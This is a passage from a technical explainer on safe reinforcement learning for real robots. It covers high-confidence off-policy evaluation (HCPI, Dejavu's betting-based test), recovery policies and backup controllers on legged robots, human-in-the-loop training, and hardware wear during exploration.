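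Sometimes even the best analysis can't make up for too little data. *Exponential Hardness of Off-Policy Evaluation under History-Dependent Logging* (2026) constructs grid worlds in which the recording policy's choices depend on earlier events, and calculates how many episodes the best possible test needs to succeed 90% of the time. The number rises from 43 for 4-step episodes to 143,982 for 24-step episodes, an increase of about 50% with each added step.

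With a log of realistic size, engineers can therefore test only candidates that closely resemble the baseline. To raise a probability from 0.1 to 0.5, they would have to make several small changes, test each one, and collect a new log under each accepted policy.

### From an estimate to a safety test

An estimate of 4.5% with a wide margin of error isn't enough to decide whether a robot may run. *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) showed how to compute a lower bound that a policy's true score exceeds with a chosen probability, using only runs recorded under other policies. Their *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (2015) turned the bound into a procedure, known as HCPI, that uses a fifth of the recorded runs to search for a promising candidate policy and the rest to test it once.

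The split matters because a search over thousands of policies will find some that, by luck, look safe on the runs used for the search. HCPI also limits how far a candidate can move from the baseline. It can mix the two policies, and if the new one has a weight of 0.1, an action the baseline takes with probability 0.1 ends up with a probability between 0.09 and 0.19.

Thomas and colleagues tested the method on two simulated tasks and on a model of targeted advertising built from a company's data. On Mountain Car, a standard task in which a weak car has to rock its way out of a valley, the strictest version found an improvement after 900 recorded runs. Choosing the mixing share by cross-validation cut this to 400. Wrong approvals occurred less than 0.6% of the time, below the permitted 5%.

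That 5% applies to each update separately. The original paper stated that over $k$ updates the chance of approving at least one bad policy was at most twice the chance for a single update. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*, corrected "twice" to "$k$ times". At 5% per update, the corrected bound reaches 100% after 20 updates, so it gives no guarantee to an engineer who plans to improve a robot in many small steps.

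### How Dejavu decides

Dejavu, the method that Tangri and Calliess published in November 2026, keeps one guarantee for any number of updates. It trains its candidates in a simulator and tests them on the real machine's log:

1. Engineers verify that the first baseline policy is safe, using its own runs.
2. A learning algorithm trains a candidate in the simulator, starting from the baseline and losing reward for departing from its action probabilities. The candidate is then frozen.
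3. The program computes the candidate's weighted cost on the baseline's recorded runs and derives an upper confidence bound.
4. If the bound is at or below the cost limit, the candidate becomes the new baseline, and a new log begins. Otherwise the old baseline keeps driving and adds runs to the log until the candidate passes, reaches its data budget or looks unlikely to pass in time.
5. After a refusal, the log remains available for the next candidate.

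For each run of at most $H$ steps, the weighted cost is

$$X=\sum_{t<H}\gamma_c^t\,\min(\rho_{0:t},\,\rho_{\max})\,c_t .$$

The cap $\rho_{\max}$ keeps a single run from dominating the result. With an upper bound $U_n$ on the average of $X$ after $n$ runs, Dejavu promotes the candidate if

$$U_n+\frac{\gamma_c^H c_{\max}}{1-\gamma_c}\le \ell .$$

The second term allows for the largest possible cost after the recording stops. With a discount factor of 0.99 and runs of 1,000 steps, this term is only 0.004.

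An ordinary 95% bound is valid for a number of runs fixed in advance. An engineer who recalculates it every evening and stops at the first good result has many chances to be lucky. Dejavu avoids this with a bound that works like a series of bets against the claim that the candidate's cost is at the limit. The capital starts at 1, and after every run the program multiplies it by

$$1+\lambda\,(m-Y),$$

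where $Y$ is the run's weighted cost rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, $m$ is the limit on the same scale, and $\lambda$ is a stake chosen before the program looks at the run. If the candidate's true cost is at or above the limit, the capital does not grow on average. The probability that it ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is then at most $\alpha$, however often anyone checks. Reaching $1/\alpha$ is equivalent to the upper bound falling to the limit.

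With a rescaled limit of 0.2, a stake of 0.625 and an $\alpha$ of 5%, a run without cost multiplies the capital by 1.125, so 26 such runs in a row bring it above 20 and the candidate passes. A run with the maximum cost halves the capital, and it takes six runs without cost to recover. Doubling the stake to 1.25 would reduce the requirement to 14 runs without cost, but a single run with the maximum cost would then wipe out the capital permanently. Dejavu caps the stake at half the value at which this happens.

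The candidate must not depend on the log used to test it. If engineers correct the simulator's friction using the current log and then retrain the candidate, they cannot test it on that same log. They may use logs from earlier baselines to correct the simulator.

### One error budget for all updates

Dejavu divides a total error budget, 7.5% in the experiments, among successive baselines. The first gets half, the second a sixth, the third a twelfth, and so on, with the fractions adding up to 1. Each baseline's first candidate gets part of that baseline's share, and the rest is reserved for later candidates in case of refusals. Dejavu fixes all these levels before the baseline's log begins.

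When a candidate passes, the permitted error from its test carries over to the next baseline's first test. The total error probability still stays within its limit. If the promoted policy is safe, the test made no error, so its permitted error is still available. If the policy is unsafe, the guarantee has already failed, and later errors cannot make it fail again. In a run of uninterrupted promotions, the permitted error per test rises from 1.9% to 2.7% and 3.2%, and approaches 4.8%.

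Refusals lower the level $\alpha$, but the data needed grows only with the logarithm of $1/\alpha$. The third candidate tested on the first baseline's log has a level of 0.3%, a sixth of the first candidate's, and needs roughly 45% more data for the same evidence.

The experiments allowed another 2.5% for the possibility that the first baseline was unsafe. Dejavu therefore guarantees, with a probability of at least 90%, that no policy it ever deploys has an average cost above the limit.

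### What a poor simulator costs

The test uses only real runs and known action probabilities, so the simulator's errors matter only through the *slack* $s$, the distance between the candidate's real cost and the limit. If weighted costs vary a lot between runs, the number of runs needed is roughly proportional to

$$\ln\frac{1}{\alpha}\left(1+\frac{\sigma^2}{s^2}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the weighted cost. Suppose the limit is 10 and the simulator gives a candidate a cost of 6. If the real cost is also 6, the slack is 4. If the simulator was too optimistic and the real cost is 9, the slack is 1, and the test needs about 16 times as many runs. If the real cost is 12, more data makes a wrong promotion no more likely than the test's level allows. The simulation lemma's bound on excess cost limits how far the slack can shrink.

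### Results on simulated "production" machines

Tangri and Calliess tested Dejavu on three benchmarks with 20 training runs each. The target environments, which they call "production", were all simulators rather than physical machines. The tasks were a two-legged runner with a speed limit, a vehicle that had to reach a goal while avoiding hazard regions, and a four-by-four grid with icy tiles. The researchers deliberately made the training simulators optimistic. For example, the production vehicle responded more strongly to commands than its training version and carried them out one step late.

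Dejavu stayed within its 10% budget on all three benchmarks and earned more reward than the other methods that stayed safe. HCPI was also safe but hardly improved on its starting policy. Constrained policy optimization (CPO), a standard algorithm that learned directly in the production environment, earned the most reward but often deployed policies above the cost limit. *SPiDR* stayed safe but earned less reward than Dejavu. It used no production data apart from the trials that set its penalty weight, and the researchers did not count those trials.

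Twenty runs per benchmark are too few to check a 10% figure closely. Even if none of the 20 produced an unsafe policy, the true failure rate could still be 13.9%. The comparison with CPO is stronger evidence because CPO's violations were frequent.

The main obstacle on a real robot is the amount of data needed. On the speed-limit task, Dejavu used an average of 9.6 million production steps, which would take eleven days of nonstop running at ten steps a second. The betting rule accounts for much of this. The weights were capped at about 2.7, so the weighted cost of a run could reach 272, while the cost limit was 5. When costs are rescaled to between 0 and 1, the limit is only 0.018, and a run with no cost raises the betting capital by less than 1%. Even a candidate that never exceeded the speed limit would need about 430 recorded runs of 1,000 steps to pass the first test.

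The cap also weakens the proof. Cutting off large weights lowers the estimated cost, which can make an unsafe policy look safe, so the theorem assumes that the weights never reach the cap. Some did, and the average capped weight, which should be 1, fell to 0.98 on the icy grid, 0.92 for the vehicle and 0.80 for the runner. If the runner's weights had lost 20% evenly throughout each run, the bound could have understated the cost by up to 20. But the loss grows along a run, and discounting gives late steps little influence, so the error was probably far smaller. The deployed policies' measured costs support this, although the theorem did not strictly apply to the runner benchmark.

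### Independent runs, repeated starts and a fixed floor

Dejavu assumes that the machine and its surroundings do not change, and that the recorded runs are independent and start from the same distribution of states. Tangri and Calliess acknowledge that many working systems run without resets and change over time.

Crossings can be far from independent. Suppose the floor is damp one day in ten, and the candidate would collide on 20% of damp crossings but only 0.5% of dry ones. Its long-run collision rate is 2.45%. If the engineers collect all their runs in two days, there is an 81% chance that both are dry, and the rate estimated from the log will then be about 0.5%, however many crossings it contains. With a limit of 1%, the test could approve this candidate far more often than its stated error rate. The relevant sample size is closer to the number of days than the number of crossings.

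The robot's starting position causes a similar problem. If a technician carries the robot back to the same mark after every recorded crossing, the log contains only runs that start at that mark. In daily use, each crossing starts where the last one ended, perhaps with the robot askew against a wall.

Waxing the floor invalidates the guarantee, even for the policy already in use. Thomas and colleagues warned in 2015 that their guarantees become approximate when conditions change, and mentioned that companies often retrain advertising policies daily for this reason. Engineers can discard runs from before a change, but a test that needs 430 crossings will never finish if the robot makes 100 a day and the floor changes every three days.

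### Dangers the baseline never met

Importance sampling fails in a different way if the candidate does something the baseline never does. Suppose the baseline never drives faster than 1 metre a second and the candidate sometimes drives at 2. The log contains no fast steps to reweight, so fast crossings add nothing to the estimated cost. Thomas and colleagues note that the method underestimates a policy's score in this situation. If the score is a reward, the estimate errs on the side of safety and may lead engineers to reject a good policy, but if the score is a cost, the underestimate makes a dangerous policy look safe.

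The average weight gives some warning. If the candidate drives fast on 30% of crossings, the average will be near 0.7 instead of 1. But for the run of ten close passes, the shortfall is only 0.001, which would be too small to distinguish from the noise.

Many working controllers also choose the same action every time in a given state, so the log contains no alternative actions. Engineers can add small random variations to the baseline, but this is a form of exploration and must itself be safe. Deng, Shin and colleagues (2026) add in *RoboFQE* that robot datasets rarely record the action probabilities, which are needed to compute the weights.

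Even where the policies overlap, a good baseline produces few failures to learn from. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) reports a failure rate of about 3.6 in 10,000 for a policy on the Go2 robot. At that rate, collecting a hundred failures takes about 280,000 runs, or more than six months at one run a minute. The paper's remedy is to start more runs in situations where failure is likely, then correct for this with importance weights on the situations. On a real robot, this method produces failures faster, so it is suitable only for failures that the robot and its surroundings can survive.

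### Evaluation without action probabilities

Deng and colleagues avoid the weights by training a network to predict success. For each recorded state and action, it estimates the chance that the task succeeds if the robot takes that action and then follows the candidate. At the last step of a run, the training target is the recorded outcome. At earlier steps, it is the network's own prediction for the next recorded state and the action the candidate would choose there. Repeated fitting carries information about outcomes back to the start of the task.

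In simulated manipulation tasks of up to 520 steps, the method's estimates were off by 5.63%, compared with 54.4% for the best competing method that generates runs with a learned model. It was also more accurate than such methods on a real SO-101 arm. The log must cover the actions the candidate policy would choose, because the network otherwise extrapolates. The method estimates task success and provides no confidence bound, so it cannot replace a safety test.

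Testing on older data can still help engineers choose which policies to try. *Physical AI* describes a related method for robotic grasping that ranked 15 policies almost in the order of their real success rates, with a rank correlation of 0.94. The survey concludes that such methods help engineers choose between policies but cannot validate behaviour missing from the logs.

### Learning a policy from robot logs

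Logs can also be used for training. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) defines *offline reinforcement learning* as learning only from a fixed dataset, without acting on the machine during training. Training therefore adds no risk, but the algorithm has no way to detect its own errors. It selects actions with high predicted value, and when those actions are rare in the log, their value is often overestimated. The same selection effect occurred with policies trained in a faulty simulator.

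Hausdörfer, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) found in *Learning Where it Matters* that the contents of the log can matter more than its size. They used a real Franka arm to press one LEGO brick onto another. A person demonstrated the movement once, and the arm then repeated it by itself, choosing a random action 80% of the time during the final few millimetres. A filter pulled the arm back whenever it left a small sphere around the target. In 2.5 hours the arm recorded 500 attempts, 375 of them successful.

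The policy trained offline on this log succeeded in 94% of 50 trials. The same algorithm reached 30% when trained on a human operator's successful attempts, and 20% when trained on a log that the arm had collected without random actions. Nearly perfect attempts contain little information about how to recover from a bad one. The operator's log had a similar number of data points but spread them over the whole movement, so part of the gap between 94% and 30% comes from where the data lay. The 20% result is a fairer comparison, because the arm collected both of its logs at the same spot and for the same length of time.

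Across the team's assembly tasks, the full system, which also used conventional motion planning, reduced peak contact forces by 49% on average, partly because of a separate force limit on the final push. Random exploration was acceptable because the movements were tiny, the controller regulated force, and missing a brick does no harm. Steering that is 80% random would be a poor way to collect data near a staircase, where a mistake could cause a fall.

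Adding records of failures to the training data does not always make a policy safer. In *Learning from Demonstration with Failure Awareness for Safe Robot Navigation*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained a wheeled robot on simulated logs, with a tenth of the data coming from runs that ended in a collision. When they mixed these with the successful runs, the policy collided in 14.8% of simulated tests, compared with 12.3% when they trained on successful runs alone. When they used the collision runs only to learn which situations are bad, not as examples of what to do, the rate was 10.9%. The gap between 12.3% and 10.9% is small enough to be due to chance. They also ran the finished policies on a real TurtleBot2 and a Go2, but reported only example routes, not collision rates.

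## Learning sessions on real robots

Logged data cannot show what follows an action that the old policy never took. The robot eventually has to try such actions on its own hardware, and engineers need a procedure that keeps it from wrecking itself. *What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (2026), by As, Tirumala and colleagues, compares such procedures in more than 100 training runs on three machines. A Franka arm had to find a cube with a camera, grasp it and lift it to a target. A Unitree Go1 followed commands to walk and turn, and a remote-controlled race car had to park at a chosen spot as quickly as possible.

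The team used an existing algorithm, soft actor-critic, which trains a policy network alongside a value network. The value network predicts how much reward the robot will collect after taking a given action in a given state. The researchers varied choices that most papers don't mention, such as which old data to keep and how often to change the policy, and ran each version with three random seeds.

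### Limits and a starting policy

Before the first run, engineers decide which states the robot must avoid and how to keep it out of them. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) built one such limit into the controller that drives their robot arms. The controller acts like a spring between the arm and a moving target position, and it caps how far the target can get ahead of the arm. This limits how hard a blocked arm can push, whatever the network commands. A safety filter can enforce other limits.

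The robot also needs a policy to start from. As and colleagues trained theirs in simulation and found that simulated scores poorly predicted which policy would work well on the robot. They trained one Go1 policy on 128 randomized variants of the simulator and another on 8,192. Both did about equally well in simulation, but on the real robot the policy trained on 128 variants was less stable and earned much less reward.

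The policy from 8,192 variants walked well without further training. For the main experiments, the team therefore cut the highest forward speed in simulated training from 1.5 to 0.5 metres a second, so that the Go1 had something left to learn. With the other two starting policies, the arm reached the cube but often failed to grasp it, and the car overshot its parking spot.

### The downward spiral

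Further training on the robot can make a mediocre starting policy worse. The value network learned in the simulator, so its predictions reflect simulated physics. Suppose it gives cornering at 2 metres a second a value of 10 and cornering at 1 metre a second a value of 8, because simulated tyres always grip. On the real floor the wheeled robot slides, and fast cornering is worth only 4. The policy still chooses it, and the slide carries the robot close to a wall, where it hardly ever went in simulation. The network's predictions there are little better than guesses, and some are far too high. The next policy update favours the overrated actions, which lead the robot into states where the predictions are even less reliable, a cycle researchers call the *downward spiral*.

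New data would eventually correct the ratings, but the policy may change before that happens. In simulation, As and colleagues reproduced the effect with a race car whose physics changed slightly after training. With the ordinary algorithm, the value network began to overrate actions in many states while the car's performance fell.

Their analysis shows what controls the damage. The value network is updated $M$ times before each policy update, and its initial error $e$ distorts that policy update by at most

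$$\beta\, c\, q^{M} e ,$$

where $\beta$ is the policy's learning rate, $c$ measures how strongly the policy responds to errors in the ratings, and $q$, a number below 1, is the share of the error that survives one value update. If $q$ is 0.9, a single value update leaves 90% of the error, and 20 updates leave 12%. In simulated comparisons, the team also lowered $\beta$ from 0.0003 to 0.00001, the value it used on the real robots. Together, the two changes make the bound on each policy update about 220 times smaller. The formula assumes small errors and value updates that always reduce them, so it explains the remedy without guaranteeing that it works on a given robot.

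### Recording first and updating slowly

The first remedy is to run the robot on its starting policy with learning switched off and record the data, so the value network has real data to learn from before the policy first changes. This *warm start* took 5,000 steps on the arm and the Go1, and 1,250 on the car, or about 21 seconds of driving at 60 decisions a second. Without it, performance dropped noticeably on the Go1 and the car, while the arm still learned well.

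A warm start also lets engineers watch the policy before it changes. It does not make the policy safe, because a car that overshoots its parking spot will overshoot during the warm start too.

Reusing data from earlier sessions can also help. The team ran four sessions in a row on each of three robots, and every session after the first also used the recordings from earlier ones. In these later sessions, old recordings supplied half of the training examples at the start, and their share then fell to zero. All three robots learned better as recordings accumulated. Simulated data can also stabilize early learning, but the team phased it out over five episodes because its physics doesn't match the real robot's. Recordings made before a change of floor would also have the wrong physics.

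The third remedy is to update the policy only once for every 20 value updates, at the lower learning rate. All three robots improved with this schedule. When the team instead updated the policy after every value update and used one learning rate for both networks, training was unstable and none of them improved, even after a warm start. The hardware comparison changed the update frequency and the learning rate together, so it doesn't separate their effects.

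All value and policy updates happen between episodes, because computing them takes longer than the time between two of the robot's decisions. Each pause allows 1,250 value updates and about 62 policy updates. The policy therefore stays fixed while the robot is moving, and a supervisor can stop the session before the next version runs.

With the full procedure, the Franka arm grasped and lifted the cube almost every time after roughly ten minutes of training, including resets and sending data over the internet. The car parked faster and more precisely after 20 trials, and the Go1 got better at handling commands that were not used in simulation.

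### Resets, interventions and logs

The robot and its surroundings have to return to a starting state after each episode. In this study, people reset them by hand. People were also still needed for safety, according to As and colleagues, so someone has to supervise the robot for the whole training session.

The supervisor's other job is to intervene by stopping the robot or taking over the controls. This prevents damage, but it also means nobody learns whether the robot would have recovered by itself.

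The learning algorithm needs only the state, action, next state and reward in its replay buffer, but engineers who want evidence about safety need a fuller log. If a person or a backup controller overrode the policy, the log should contain the proposed action, the action the robot carried out and the reason for the override. Recording the probability of each proposed action adds almost no overhead and makes later off-policy evaluation possible.

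The reward curves that As and colleagues plotted over training are good evidence about whether learning is stable, but they don't give a rate of falls or collisions. The systems that follow differ mainly in what takes over when the learner gets into trouble, and several of them counted such events.

### Recovery policies on legged robots

A legged robot can't simply stop when something goes wrong, because stopping mid-step may make it fall. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), by researchers at Google and their university partners, addresses this with a second controller. A learner policy practises the task, and a recovery policy takes over when the robot is close to falling.

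The switch depends on a *trigger set*, a list of states that are dangerous but still recoverable. For the Unitree A1, a four-legged robot weighing 12.7 kg, the set included any body height outside 20 to 30 centimetres, a roll or pitch of more than about 15 degrees, and a sideways speed above half a metre a second. The full rule has two parts:

- If the robot is in the trigger set, the recovery policy acts.
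- Once the recovery policy has control, it keeps it until a simplified model of the robot predicts that the learner would stay out of the trigger set for the next $w$ steps.

The second part stops control from switching back and forth between the two controllers at the edge of the set. In simulated training of a narrow "catwalk" gait, looking 20 steps ahead (about a third of a second) cut falls from 551 to 204 in 13,600 attempts, compared with not looking ahead. It also nearly doubled the use of the recovery policy and slightly lowered the reward.

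The real robot had too little computing time for the prediction, so the team set $w$ to zero and ran the recovery policy for one second each time. They had also trained a neural network for recovery, but a conventional controller tuned in simulation worked better on hardware. The controller placed the feet 63% further apart than usual, according to Yang and colleagues' project page.

| Task on the real robot | Data collection | Total time on hardware | Falls | Result |
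|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking with less energy | 45 minutes | 94 minutes | 0 | 34% less energy than the standard trot |
| Catwalk | 29 minutes | 87 minutes | 0 | Feet 41% closer together |
| Balancing on two legs | 28 minutes | 115 minutes | 4 | Up to four jumps in a row |

*Learning Locomotion Skills Safely in the Real World* (Yang, 2022) reports the four falls. The two time columns differ because of automatic resets, in which the robot walked back to its starting place. The resets took more than half the time on every task, but nobody had to carry the robot during the first two tasks. A battery lasted about 30 minutes, and the totals exclude the time for changing it.

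As the walking gait improved, the recovery policy's share of the steps dropped from 20% to almost none. In the two-legged task, its share dropped only from 82.5% to 67.5%, so the learner controlled the robot for about a third of the time late in training. The low number of falls on that task is therefore mostly evidence about the recovery policy.

Forty-five minutes without a fall is limited evidence of safety. If falls come at random at a steady rate, the true rate could still be as high as four an hour, at 95% confidence. The comparison with other methods is stronger evidence. Yang and colleagues report that several standard algorithms could not complete the ten attempts needed for one policy update without a fall. An earlier system, Recovery RL, avoided falls, but it used a network trained on worst-case behaviour to determine when to switch to its recovery policy. On the catwalk task,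 the recovery policy was in control for 75.6% of the steps before the first update with this network, compared with 6.8% with the trigger set.

The protection depends on where engineers draw the boundary of the trigger set, the states in which the recovery policy takes over. Yang and colleagues adjusted this set on the real A1 while a random policy controlled the robot. That work is risky, and the 45 minutes do not include it. With a looser set on the two-leg task, the recovery policy took over too late to get the feet into position.

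### Removing dangerous actions beforehand

A recovery policy takes over only once the learner is in trouble. *SLAC* (Hu, Stone and Martín-Martín, 2025) instead changes the actions the learner can choose from. The robot in the study, a Tiago with two arms and a wheeled base, needs 17 numbers for every action, and choosing all 17 at random would soon drive an arm into the furniture.

SLAC first trains a *decoder* in a crude simulator that took less than 20 minutes to build for each scene. The decoder turns a simple choice into five seconds of coordinated movement. Its task-independent training reward encourages movements that affect one thing at a time, such as the position of the base or the contact with a whiteboard, and penalizes large or jerky actions, collisions and excessive force. On the real robot, the decoder stays fixed and a new policy learns which of its movements to use. In fifty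 minutes of practice, the robot performs 30,000 low-level actions, but the policy makes only about 600 choices.

The researchers compared SLAC with two methods that also learn on the real robot: SERL, which learns from scratch with low-level actions, and RLPD, which continues training a policy from the simulator. Each method had 50 minutes per task.

| Task | SLAC: successes in 10 tests, violations in training | SERL | RLPD |
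|---|---|---|---|
| Wipe a whiteboard | 9, 1 | 0, 8 | 4, 34 |
| Wipe it with an obstacle in the way | 8, 4 | 0, 22 | 2, 37 |
| Push rubbish into a tray | 9, 0 | 0, 6 | 3, 26 |
| Sweep rubbish into a bag | 7, 0 | 0, 9 | 0, 33 |

RLPD broke the safety limits 130 times, nearly three times as often as SERL, although it had the benefit of simulated training. But SERL never learned any of the tasks, and a robot that rarely touches the board has fewer chances to press too hard. SLAC's advantage is more convincing because it had the fewest violations and the most successes.

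Four of SLAC's five violations occurred in the task with the obstacle, a bin that was missing from the simulated scene. The numbers are small, but one would expect more violations in this task because the decoder had no chance to learn to avoid the bin. A person would present a similar problem. The whiteboard decoder receives data on the robot's joints, its previous action, and its distance, angle and contact with the board. If someone stepped in front of the robot, the policy could not choose a different movement until the current one ended, up to five seconds later.

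### A backup controller that supplies examples

*Real-DRL* (Mao, Cai and Sha, 2025) uses a second controller both as a backup and to teach the learner. Yang and colleagues' system stored the action the learner proposed and deducted a point whenever the recovery policy took over, so the learner could discover which actions led to a takeover but not how to recover. Real-DRL instead stores what the backup controller did and how the robot responded.

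The backup controller, called the teacher, relies on a physical model. In the experiment with a real A1 robot, the safety limits allowed the body to deviate by up to 12 centimetres from the commanded height and by up to 0.6 metres a second from the commanded speed. The teacher takes over well inside these limits because sensing, computation and the motors' response all take time. If the inner boundary were set at half the permitted deviation, the teacher would step in at a deviation of 6 centimetres in height. It then uses the latest sensor readings to calculate a new control law that brings the robot back towards the middle of the safe region.

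The learner keeps two replay buffers, one for its own experience and one for the teacher's. The teacher's share of each training batch depends on a number $V$, which is 0 at the centre of the safe region and reaches 1 near the edge. In the simplest version, a batch of $L$ examples contains $L\,V$ from the teacher, rounded up. With a batch of 512, 128 examples come from the teacher when $V$ is 0.25, and all of them do close to the edge. Without this rule, batches would contain few examples of danger, because most steps are uneventful.

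Mao and colleagues prove that the teacher keeps the robot within the limits if the error of its physical model stays below a known bound. Barrier functions require the same kind of assumption, and nobody can verify it in advance for ground the robot has never walked on. The system therefore estimates the error while running and adds a correction when the error grows too large, but the estimate comes from the previous time step, so it would lag behind a sudden slip.

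On the real robot, training took 20 episodes of 15 seconds, or five minutes. The researchers switched the teacher off in the first and last episodes to test the learner alone. By the last episode it stayed within the limits, while a policy trained in simulation with randomized friction and delays did not. The full system also kept the A1 within its limits when people kicked or pushed it, when a load of about 1.8 kg dropped onto its back, and when the onboard computer stalled. These few video demonstrations show that the backup can cope with such events, but there are too few to estimate a failure rate.

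### A person as the backup

For tasks such as plugging a memory card into a motherboard, it is hard to write down either a trigger set or a physical model. Luo and colleagues use a person instead. Their system, HIL-SERL, goes through these steps for each task:

1. An operator steers the arm to collect about 200 images of success and 1,000 of failure, which takes around five minutes. A network learns to tell them apart and provides the reward.
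2. The operator demonstrates the task 20 to 30 times.
3. The robot practises, and the operator takes over with a hand controller when it gets stuck or heads for a state it can't recover from.
4. As the policy improves, the operator intervenes less often and more briefly, until no interventions are needed.

The computer keeps one buffer for demonstrations and another for everything that happens in training, and it draws half of every batch from each. It stores the operator's corrections in both buffers, but the policy's own actions only in the second. If the first buffer holds 4,000 steps and the second 32,000, a correction is nine times as likely to appear in a batch as the mistake that prompted it.

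Most tasks took between 1 and 2.5 hours of training, but fitting a timing belt over pulleys with two arms took 6 hours. Every policy succeeded in all 100 of its test attempts. Policies trained to imitate people averaged 49.7% success, although most of them had the same number of demonstrations and corrections. The corrections mattered most on the harder tasks. With 200 demonstrations but no corrections, the same reinforcement learning algorithm succeeded 48% of the time on the memory card task and 0% on the car dashboard task.

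There is less evidence about safety. The motherboard still worked after the arm had assembled it, so training had not ruined the delicate parts, but the paper does not report how many excessive forces or near misses occurred. The falling intervention rate is also an ambiguous measure of safety, because operators stepped in to save time as well as to prevent harm, and they deliberately helped less as training went on. In two of the tasks, flipping an object in a pan and whipping a block out of a Jenga tower, the robot moved too fast for anyone to correct it.

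Interventions can distort the value network's estimates. If the operator repeatedly rescues the arm and completes the task, the network learns that the states before the rescue usually end in success. Luo and colleagues warn that long interventions of this kind cause overestimation and unstable training, and they recommend short, specific corrections.

Later researchers have tried to make robots learn more from each correction. *ReF-HIL* (2026), for example, compares a new method with HIL-SERL on five real tasks and measures how much help the robot needed and how often it succeeded.

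### Data about danger and the labour behind them

| System | Data about danger | Human labour |
|---|---|---|
| As and colleagues | Low rewards after failed attempts | Manual reset after each episode, constant supervision |
| Yang and colleagues | Proposed actions that led to a takeover, and falls | Tuning the trigger set on the robot, changing batteries |
| Hu and colleagues | Collisions and excessive force | Building a rough simulator, resetting the task |
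| Mao and colleagues | States near the limits, with the action that led back | Writing the physical model and the limits |
| Luo and colleagues | Corrections by the operator, without a stated reason | Demonstrations, then supervision for an hour or more per task |

Real-DRL produces the most useful records for learning to recover, because it stores them separately and pairs each dangerous state with a response that worked. However, these records cover only dangers that the engineers described in advance, here the wrong height or speed, while a human operator can also react to problems nobody modeled, such as a bent pin or a frayed cable. HIL-SERL's recordings would be far more valuable for safety if the operator also pressed a button to mark which corrections prevented damage.

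Real-DRL and the recovery policy need an expert during preparation but little help afterwards, so the human work per hour of training falls as training continues. HIL-SERL needs less expertise, but someone has to sit beside the arm for each new task. At the times above, ten tasks would take 10 to 25 hours of close attention, plus the demonstrations.

A well-protected session also yields less information about where the safety limits lie. SLAC had no violations in the two tabletop tasks, so its recordings of them contain no collisions. Takeovers by a backup controller are a compromise. They produce many records of the robot approaching danger without an accident, but those records don't show how many approaches would have ended in an accident without the takeover.

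### From one hour to several months

A robot that works eight hours a day for three months runs for about 720 hours. To show that it falls less than once in that time, at 95% confidence, engineers would need about 2,160 hours without a fall. Of the learning sessions described here with no recorded falls or violations, the longest were SLAC's on the two tabletop tasks, which lasted 50 minutes each.

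Even those minutes came from several versions of the policy, because it kept changing. Tests of the finished version are more informative, but 100 successes in a row are still compatible with a failure rate of 3%. At that rate, an arm that inserts one memory card a minute would fail about 14 times in an eight-hour day.

Sessions also cover a narrow range of conditions. In the memory-card task, the starting position varied by 4 centimetres, and Luo and colleagues say that they did not test their policies in unstructured surroundings. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) similarly criticises newer systems that learn with human help for not explicitly handling changes in the camera image. If a policy is trained in one afternoon, its data may not include the same bench in winter light.

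Short sessions also end before slow effects appear. Real-DRL's training lasted five minutes, but the loaded Go2 described earlier overheated after 19 minutes of steady walking, and gears and cables wear over weeks.

Resetting to a prepared state before every attempt also hides problems, because researchers cannot see how errors build up from one attempt to the next.

If the robot goes on learning after the supervisor has left, the downward spiral can start again. As and colleagues tested a change in conditions after training by reducing the friction under two simulated legged robots. Infrequent, small policy updates made learning much more stable there too, but the researchers had made the change themselves and knew when it happened. In a customer's building, the floor may become slippery overnight, and the first sign could be a fall with nobody there to step in.

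## Protecting the hardware during trial and error

Supervisors and backup controllers can prevent accidents, but ordinary practice still wears a robot out. Most learning algorithms choose actions partly at random. If an algorithm draws each command independently of the last, a joint reverses direction at about two steps in three. At each reversal, the gear teeth cross the small gap between them and strike the other side. The software that Lupu and colleagues adapted for the Open Ant, their small four-legged robot, normally starts with 5,000 random steps. At 0.12 seconds a step, every joint would reverse about 3,300 times in ten minutes before learning begins.

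Overheating is harder to notice. A motor's torque is roughly proportional to its current, and its heating to the square of the current. The knee motors in the cheaper version of the Open Ant can supply 0.28 newton-metres continuously, but standing on two bent legs takes about 0.54. In that position, a motor produces nearly four times the heat it can get rid of.

Falls and collisions do their damage within milliseconds. If a body of mass $m$ falls from a height $h$ and stops over a distance $d$, the average force on it is about

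$$F = \frac{mgh}{d}.$$

A 5 kg part that falls one metre and stops within half a millimetre takes an average force of 98,000 newtons. If it stops over a centimetre, the force is 4,900 newtons. A metal shell hitting concrete is close to the first case.

An arm can also do damage by hitting something too fast. Suppose the moving part of an arm weighs 5 kg and hits a table, and the arm and table have a combined stiffness of 10,000 newtons per metre. The force peaks at 22 newtons if the arm is moving at 0.1 metres a second, and at 224 newtons if it is moving at 1 metre a second.

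While developing the Open Ant, Lupu and colleagues saw a hip cover fracture, leg housings crack, an outer shell split and plastic gears wear down. One leg broke during a learning run, possibly because a missing screw had weakened it. Vibration also kept loosening the power plug momentarily, which cut communication with the motors until the team wired the supply directly to the board. *Real-Time Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Tasks with a Parallel Soft Robot* (Avtges, Ketchum and colleagues, 2025) mentions an earlier soft arm whose actuators kept breaking during 20 hours of training. Damage is most expensive on humanoids, which can break in a single fall.

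### Gentler commands, cooler motors and limits on force

The simplest way to protect the hardware is to explore less violently. Lupu and colleagues cut the random steps at the start of training from 5,000 to 2,000 (about four minutes), and the robot learned about as well. They also limited each knee to a 20-degree range and each hip to a 45-degree range during learning with soft actor-critic.

Avtges and colleagues smoothed the commands by averaging each new one with the previous one. Suppose the previous command has a weight of 0.7 and the new one 0.3. With independent random commands, the typical jump between steps shrinks by 77%, but the range of movements the robot tries also shrinks, by 58%. If engineers enlarge the noise to restore the range, the jumps are still 45% smaller than without smoothing.

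Smoothing slows a robot's response in an emergency. With the same weights, a robot that suddenly needs full braking reaches only two-thirds of it after three decisions. Engineers can let a safety filter bypass the smoothing, though this occasionally jolts the gears.

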